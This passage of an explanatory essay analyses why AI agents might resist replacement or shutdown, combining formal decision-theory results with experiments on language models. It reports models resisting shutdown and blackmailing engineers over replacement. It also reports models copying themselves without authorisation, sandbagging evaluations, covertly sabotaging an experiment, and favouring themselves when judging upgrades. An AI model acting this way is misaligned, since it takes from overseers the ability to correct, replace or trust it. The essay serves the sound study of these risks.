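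Without the ten deliveries, the ignorant scheduler would be exactly indifferent, as Everitt and colleagues prove for such agents in general. They also prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will only change to policies that do equally well in the situations it actually meets. The ignorant agent sets V_rep equal to V_stay however bad the successor is, so it has no reason to resist replacement or to avoid wrecking its own hardware.

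A hedonistic agent, like the maximiser in the LessWrong discussion, values each moment by the goal it has at that moment. One example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to give itself the maximum utility whatever happens. Afterwards it may not care whether anyone shuts it down, or it may care only about surviving to enjoy its meaningless score.

Designers can't rely on an agent's ignorance to stop it from resisting replacement. Everitt and colleagues expect that the more generally intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to discover that it can alter itself, and an agent that discovers this may also work out that somebody could replace it. They recommend building realistic agents, but concede that such an agent would resist its designers if they wanted to correct a goal they had specified wrongly. Their theorems don't directly cover that conflict,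 because in their model only the agent itself can make changes.

### What an ideal learner believes about its own death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies agents that represent their own death. It focuses mainly on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler programs, and chooses actions to maximise expected reward.

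AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can pick them out in advance. Suppose AIXI gives probability 0.5 to one observation, 0.3 to another, and none to anything else. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability of death, meaning that the agent observes nothing more and takes no further action. In general,

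probability of death = 1 − Σ P(e | history, action)

where the sum covers every possible next observation e.

An agent maximising reward provably treats this missing probability exactly as it would treat a chance of entering a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. The value is 0 because missing observations add nothing to the total reward, not because anyone chose it.

Adding the same amount to the reward for every outcome normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but it can change them here because the amount isn't added to the outcome of being removed. Suppose the scheduler handles 1,000 parcels a day and delivers 900 on time, and the company plans to remove it with 40 days left. The company could score it by giving a point for each parcel delivered on time, or by taking away a point for each late one. The two daily scores always differ by 1,000, so they rank any two routes the same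 way.

| Scoring rule | Score for staying 40 days | Score after removal | What the scheduler prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each punctual parcel | +36,000 | 0 | To stay |
| −1 for each late parcel | −4,000 | 0 | To go |

Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a positive expected value, the agent avoids actions that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They admit that a suicidal agent would pose other dangers.

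The reversal occurs only if the agent gives no value to anything that happens after its own end. If the scheduler also scored the parcels its successor handled, changing the scoring rule would lower V_stay and V_rep equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The result therefore applies to replacement only when the agent's goals are self-referential.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. It may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, in which case the agent doesn't know what happens next. One cautious approach is to assume the worst continuation.

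In one example, an agent can safely collect 1 at every step, or try to collect 2 at every step with a 50% chance each time that the observations stop before it is paid. The first step's reward counts for half its value, the next for a quarter, and so on. The safe policy is worth 1. If the observations stop because the agent dies, the risky policy is worth 2/3. If the agent doesn't know what follows and assumes the worst, it expects the smallest reward in this world, 1, at every missing step, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. The agent therefore prefers the safe policy if it interprets missing observations as death, and the risky one if it interprets them as ignorance. Assuming the worst would also undo the suicidal result, because an agent whose rewards ran from −1 to 0 would expect −1 at every step after the observations stopped.

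Martin and colleagues' other main finding is that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it will keep surviving. Suppose an agent starts out giving equal probability to two hypotheses that differ only in whether it has a 10% chance of dying each day or can't die at all. If it survives ten days, the probability it gives to the safe hypothesis rises from 50% to 74%, and after 50 days it is above 99%. By then, its estimate of its chance of dying the next day has fallen from 5% to about 0.05%, even if the true figure is still 10%. The agent can't correct this mistake because only its death would disprove the safe hypothesis, and it can't learn from its own death.

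Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it follows goes to zero in the long run. They write that AIXI learns that it will live for ever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal". For example, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

An incumbent that learned only from its own history could make the same mistake. After keeping its job through many reviews, it might estimate that the chance of replacement is close to zero. It would then expect to gain almost nothing from resisting, because resistance can't reduce the risk below zero. Most real incumbents have better evidence. For example, a scheduler that reads the company's email can learn that other schedulers have been replaced.

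### Mistakes about the successor

An agent may know that it can lose its role and still be wrong about what will follow. If the scheduler expects a successor to deliver 110,000 parcels when it would deliver only 20,000, the scheduler will help with the handover, and on average 24,000 fewer parcels will be delivered than if it had resisted. If the scheduler makes the opposite mistake, it will resist an upgrade, and the expected number of deliveries will fall by 3,000.

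Checking the successor reduces these errors but can also produce resistance. Suppose 90% of the company's successors are good, just above the break-even point of about 89%, so a scheduler with no other information would accept replacement. It then runs a test that is wrong one time in ten, whether the successor is good or bad. Out of every 100 successors, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones will fail. After a failed test, the successor therefore has only a 50% chance of being good, V_rep falls to 65,000 parcels, and the scheduler resists if it can do so without losing much. Although its reasoning is correct, half of the successors it resists would be improvements.

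*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows a related result: when an AI shares a person's goals, giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less. An incumbent that knows more should be better at choosing which successors to resist, but it won't reliably resist fewer of them.

An agent can also misjudge how much it can reduce its risk of being replaced. For example, a scheduler that aims to deliver as many parcels as possible may correctly predict that its successor would deliver 20,000 fewer. If it thinks resisting would cut the probability of replacement by 0.3, it expects to save 6,000 deliveries, which would justify resisting even if doing so meant 3,000 fewer deliveries. But if resisting actually cuts the probability by only 0.05, it saves just 1,000 deliveries on average, for a net loss of 2,000.

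### A habit of keeping resources

An agent that makes mistakes like these, or has no time to calculate, might do better with a simple rule, such as never giving up resources without a clear reason. The rule is often sensible for everyday decisions. For example, a scheduler that keeps a few vans in reserve doesn't have to work out each morning what could go wrong.

Whether the rule also works for replacement depends on the successors the agent usually meets. Suppose it can't tell good successors from bad ones, and resisting loses 3,000 parcels and lowers the risk by 0.3, as before. Always resisting then gains an average of 7,500 parcels per handover if half of all successors are good, but loses 4,650 if 95% are. A scheduler that learned to resist under a careless company would therefore lose parcels on average if it kept resisting under a careful one. It might never find this out, because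 successful resistance prevents it from seeing what the successor would have done.

Tětek and colleagues provide some support for a rule of this kind in their work on bounded rationality, which concerns agents with limited knowledge or an imperfect ability to choose. They extend Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which can change its own policy, and calculate how much value it could lose in the worst case. If the agent has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor, but otherwise chooses perfectly, the possible loss doesn't grow over time. If it sometimes chooses an action that is slightly worse than the best one, the possible loss after t steps is, up to a constant factor,

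min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the largest error the agent makes in a choice, and each step is worth between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's whole future is worth at most 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.2 by step 30, and all 10 by step 67.

The loss grows because of discounting. A change that would ruin everything from 66 steps ahead onward lowers the agent's present expected utility by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01. An agent that makes errors of that size may accept the change. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. An equally imperfect agent that never altered itself would avoid this danger, so in the worst case, never changing works better than judging each change on its merits.

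That is a good argument for caution about self-modification, but a much weaker one for a habit of resisting replacement. Tětek and colleagues study changes the agent makes to itself and assume that nobody else can correct it. When a company chooses the successor, tests it and can bring the old system back, the incumbent's rule isn't the only protection against a bad choice. Tětek and colleagues also calculate worst cases, which leave out how often a change would be an improvement. Their results don't show that holding on to vans or computing power helps, since an agent can keep all its resources and still change its policy for the worse.

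An incumbent that can't judge its successor may do better to keep the role for a while. Suppose the successor has a 90% chance of being good, and ten days of supervised testing would show the company for certain whether it is. Accepting at once gives an expected 101,000 parcels, and refusing for good gives 100,000. If the scheduler stays for the ten days and the company then hands over only to a good successor, the expected total is 0.9 × 109,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 = 108,100. The scheduler can get nearly all of that benefit by asking for a trial, without sabotage.

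## What language models do when told they will be replaced

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text and are then trained further in how to behave. Nobody gives them an explicit utility function, so we can't look up their V_stay and V_rep. But experimenters can tell a model it will soon be replaced, change one detail of the situation at a time, and see whether its behaviour follows the condition for resisting. A model with an outcome goal should stop resisting once it believes its successor shares the goal and is better at achieving it. Any model that weighs consequences should also resist less when resisting is unlikely to work.

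### Blackmail in a fictional company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues released the best-known tests through the AI company Anthropic in June 2025. As *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises the study, a model worked for a fictional company and could read its emails. In many runs it defended its original goal against both the company and its own possible replacement, sometimes with blackmail. In the version that attracted the most attention, the emails revealed that the person in charge of replacing the model was having an affair.

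Two things could set the model against the company: a conflict between its goal and the company's plans, and a plan to replace it.

| | Company plans to replace the model | No plan to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals conflict | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs | Some models still acted against the company |
| No conflict | Most models still blackmailed | The tendency didn't seem to affect Opus 4's ordinary work |

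The entry for ordinary work comes from Anthropic's wider assessment of Opus 4, which included its help with AI safety research, not from a matched experiment. The other entries show that the threat of replacement could be enough by itself, even though the emails in those runs said that the successor had exactly the same goals.

Anthropic tested a similar version on Claude Opus 4 and published the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on its behaviour. Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails described a successor that was more capable and shared its values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the successor had different values.

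Gans and Salib would predict the direction of this difference, but not its size. By the model's own values, V_rep should have been higher than V_stay, so the model should have helped with the handover. Changing the successor's values raised the rate by at most 16 percentage points, since no rate can exceed 100%.

One reply is that the model may not have believed the emails. In the June study, some models wrote that nobody could verify the claim about the successor's goals. As with the parcel scheduler, a little distrust could make resisting worthwhile. But other models wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. Some hardly considered the successor and reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. What a model writes may not reflect how it reached its decision, but these explanations don't look much like a comparison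 of V_stay with V_rep.

The scenario also pushed the model towards resisting. Anthropic had instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and had left it only two options, blackmail or acceptance. When other options were available, Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail anyone in a real office.

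In another set of tests, Opus 4's behaviour depended more on what would come after it. In a few runs it made unauthorised copies of itself on an outside server, generally when its developers were about to retrain it in ways that were clearly harmful and contrary to its values, and when an outside organisation had set up the server to deal safely with such cases. Anthropic found the behaviour hard to produce. Bostrom's claim that agents have reason to protect their goals fits this behaviour better than a general wish to keep running does.

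### What has changed since 2025

These blackmail rates do not apply to Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed in the evaluation.

Anthropic compared several kinds of training by measuring how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training the model on examples in which it resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Training on examples in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

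A model with a perfect score may still resist replacement in some settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero after training on artificial scenarios of this type, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic says its methods can't yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looks for other failures in newer models from six developers. In one scenario, a model worked in a fictional AI laboratory and had objected to an experiment that the team decided to run anyway. Nobody was about to replace the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. One other model interfered secretly once. The remaining ten never interfered secretly in 200 runs,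 although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so the failure rates can't be used to rank developers. The results do show that objecting to the work can still lead recent models to override the people in charge. An agent like this might obstruct a handover because it disapproved of the successor, even if it didn't care about keeping its own role.

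### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, published in 2026, which he calls the most comprehensive assessment of resistance to shutdown so far. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

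Schlatter and colleagues then made the instructions clearer. When they asked the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

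The models were in much the same position as the coffee-fetching robot. They had problems to solve, and the message mentioned no successor that would solve them. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the argument about shutdown, but it can't show what the models would have done if another system had been ready to finish the problems.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, whose work Thorstad also discusses, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind. They told the models that shutdown took priority and that complying meant continuing to request the next task. Resistance disappeared in all three models. It also stayed at zero when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer, more capable system. They added this notice to the clear instructions, which had already removed the resistance, so the test shows only that the prospect of replacement didn't bring it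 back. They did not test Grok 4, which resisted shutdown the most in Schlatter's experiment.

Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which resisting harmed nobody, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified. He seems right to be cautious about drawing broad conclusions. The models are also no longer current; by the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

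### The same upgrade seen from both sides

A model that recommends keeping the present system might have a good reason, since changing systems takes work and can go wrong. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) separate good reasons from bias by asking a model about the same upgrade twice, once with the model as the incumbent and once with it as the proposed successor. Both versions give the same test scores for the two systems, and the successor's are always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points. If the upgrade isn't worth the trouble, the model should recommend against it in both roles.

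They call the measure the self-preservation rate. It is the share of scenarios in which the model favours keeping the old system when it is the incumbent and favours replacing it when it is the successor. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had a rate above 40%. A selection shows how much it varied, even between models from one developer:

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
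| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

A model that answered at random would score 25% (0.5 × 0.5), so moderate rates should be interpreted with care. But a random model would also make the opposite mistake, favouring the other system in both roles, in 25% of scenarios, whereas gpt-oss-20b did so in only 0.9%.

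The researchers also asked models to judge the upgrade as outsiders. When the successor was only slightly better, the outsider often kept the old system too, so an incumbent that did the same wasn't necessarily biased. Across all scenarios, however, the outsider usually agreed with the successor. For Qwen3-8B, the outsider's verdict matched the successor's about 80% of the time and the incumbent's only about 22%. Incumbents often mentioned risks and switching costs that weren't in the information they had received, and the same models dismissed such costs when they were in the successor's role.

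The description of the successor also mattered. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate was 76.6% at baseline, 81.4% when the instructions mentioned a competitor, and 67.9% when they described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the incumbent (the same model with some further training). An incumbent with an outcome goal would react in this direction, because a modified copy is more likely to share its goal. But the drop was under 9 points, which again leaves most of the behaviour unexplained. A version of the same model that reasons at length showed a larger drop, though its rate varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance.

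When Migliarini and colleagues used real test results and the models' own names, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured a successor from its own developer. It accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any successor, including some with worse results than its own. Its willingness to be replaced may therefore reflect deference more than good judgement. A company deciding whether to switch systems would get no more useful advice from it than from a model that always defended itself.

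None of this matches a simple utility function. An agent that cared only about the quality of the work would have a rate of zero. One that cared only about its own position would favour itself however large the gap, but most models conceded more often as the gap grew. Those concessions could be strategic, since a weak argument wouldn't persuade anybody and could damage the incumbent's credibility. But extra reasoning should then have helped models defend their position, and it usually lowered the rate instead. gpt-oss-20b's rate fell from 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at its highest.

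### What a model takes itself to be

An exact copy can be an acceptable successor or a rival, depending on the incumbent's goal. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that training that never mentions replacement can move language models between these attitudes. They trained five models on short answers about what the word "I" refers to. In one version, the model is its objective, and any system that pursues the same objective is also the model. The training answers expressed no wishes or intentions.

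The researchers then described a plan to shut the model down, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute. The substitute was either an identical model or an unrelated one, and was equally good at the job in both cases.

| What the model had learned to identify with | Approved an identical substitute | Approved an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 47% | 58% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
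| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| The process now running | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with their goal accepted an identical substitute almost every time, much as an agent with an outcome goal should. Those that identified with the running process were nearly as unwilling to give way to a perfect copy as to an unrelated system, as the scheduler would be if it counted only its own deliveries. The untrained models showed neither pattern. They were slightly more willing to give way to an unrelated system than to a copy, so they don't seem to start out with the preference for a successor with the same goal that the theory predicts. The 52% is hard to interpret because the scenario left unclear whether any other system would keep pursuing the model's goal.

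Hao and Ho also asked what a model would do if it could configure a more capable successor before retiring. In 96% of answers, untrained models chose to make the successor follow the human operator. Models that identified with their goal chose this in 46% of answers, trained the successor as their own continuation in 44%, and made it put their own instructions above the operator's in 10%. So an incumbent that is easy to replace with a copy of itself may be a poor choice for building its successor, since it has a reason to make the successor a copy.

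The models gave multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations and could not act on their choices. The researchers also trained each version only once. The experiment is better evidence that training can change attitudes to replacement than that any deployed model has a particular attitude.

### Finishing the task or staying alive

The simplest explanation for the models' resistance in the maths experiment is that their goal was to finish the maths. This is still a kind of expected-utility reasoning, but with a goal that ends when the task does. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this explanation by asking for shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers, and they always complied. An agent that valued its survival, or had other plans for the future, should have resisted then too.

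Wanting to finish the task can't explain the blackmail by models that had no assigned goal. Where a model does have a task, it may be pursuing the result or merely persisting with what it has begun. One could test this by telling a model halfway through the problems that another system will complete them just as well. A model that calculates expected utility and wants the problems solved should then stop resisting, while the news should make little difference to a model that has only acquired a habit of finishing what it starts.

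Rajamanoharan and Nanda attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The models had to solve the problems and allow a shutdown that would prevent this, and nobody had told them which took priority. Clearer instructions removed the resistance, which supports this explanation. We would also expect this result from an agent that sees some benefit in continuing but gives more weight to a direct order, like the scheduler that put a fixed weight on obedience.

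Making the task more important would help to tell these explanations apart. A model that weighs an order against the value of continuing should start to resist once the task is important enough. If the only problem was ambiguity, a clear order should work however important the task is. The notice that a newer system would wipe and replace the models threatened their survival but did not make the task more important, since it was still a handful of easy maths problems.

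### Learned attachment and borrowed stories

Training can also give a model a tendency to defend its place without any calculation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes researchers deliberately creating this tendency by training a model on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. They then tested it in 36 new conversations. In one, the model was a university help-desk assistant during a change of account systems. The user asked several times for a short note about an incident, but the model also recommended keeping itself available throughout the change because it had built up knowledge of the problems. A separate judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. The effect was strongest when the training answers expressed a personal stake in continuing, not just practical reasons for it.

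This shows that a model can be taught such a tendency, but not that ordinary training teaches it. A model that valued survival for its own sake would resist even a better successor with the same goals, so the 84% rate for Opus 4 is some evidence for this explanation. An agent with that value could still be maximising expected utility, in which case its resistance would depend on its chances of success. It would have no reason to resist when nothing it did could affect the decision, because d would then be zero, whereas an agent acting from a learned habit might resist anyway.

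A little evidence suggests that models calculate how to avoid being replaced. The testing company Apollo Research found that an early version of Opus 4 could deliberately perform badly when it discovered that a good result would lead to its removal. Anthropic warns that this version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that most of the tests told the model to pursue some goal above all else.

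Models may instead be imitating what they have read. Their training text includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and an email about an affair, arriving just before a shutdown, is the sort of clue that a reader expects a character to use. Anthropic now believes that the blackmail came largely from this initial training on text, and that later training failed to discourage it. When the company trained a model on documents about the character it wanted Claude to have and on fiction about AIs behaving well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though this material was unrelated to the blackmail scenario.

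In April 2026 Fortune reported on research at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models. The article suggests that the models may have picked up a human pattern of protecting loved ones, or even strangers. The standard argument for self-preservation predicts this behaviour only if the other model's survival serves the first model's goal.

If a model is imitating stories, its resistance should depend on how much the situation resembles one, whereas resistance based on expected utility should depend only on what the model can gain or lose. An experimenter could replace the affair with something dull that would delay the switch just as effectively, such as a missing signature on a purchase order. If resistance nearly vanished, imitation would be the better explanation. The models that judged upgrades from both sides may also have been arguing for whichever role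 they had. To test this, one could ask a model to speak for an old coffee machine that an office plans to replace. If it defended the coffee machine as firmly as it defended itself, the bias would have little to do with survival.

### Suspecting a test

Many of these situations are contrived, and models sometimes notice. In one conversation, Opus 4 told its questioner that the story seemed designed to make it believe it was in danger of being replaced. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro often wondered whether getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle. A model that thinks this has no reason to believe the threat, and resisting may be its best guess at what the experimenter wants.

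Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave better. A model that wants to keep its role should accept replacement politely when it thinks its developers are watching and resist more when it thinks nobody is, like an agent that behaves well only during training. Play-acting, by contrast, should become more common as the situation looks more like a game. Comparing the same model's behaviour under both beliefs would therefore help to distinguish strategy from play-acting.

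Migliarini and colleagues came closest to such a comparison by altering a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to suspect a test. Making Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B more suspicious reduced its self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Making it less suspicious left the rate almost unchanged, at 56.2%, but the model had rarely mentioned being tested even before the change. We would expect the fall from a strategic agent, but a model might also try harder to be fair when it thinks someone is checking its fairness. Claude Haiku 4.5 is similarly hard to interpret, because it often mentioned its own conflict of interest and rarely favoured itself. The researchers couldn't alter its internal activity, so they couldn't tell whether it had set its interest aside or recognised what the test was for.

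In 12 of 20 runs in the fictional AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, we can learn almost nothing from this difference. Lynch and colleagues also note that a model may recognise a test without saying so.
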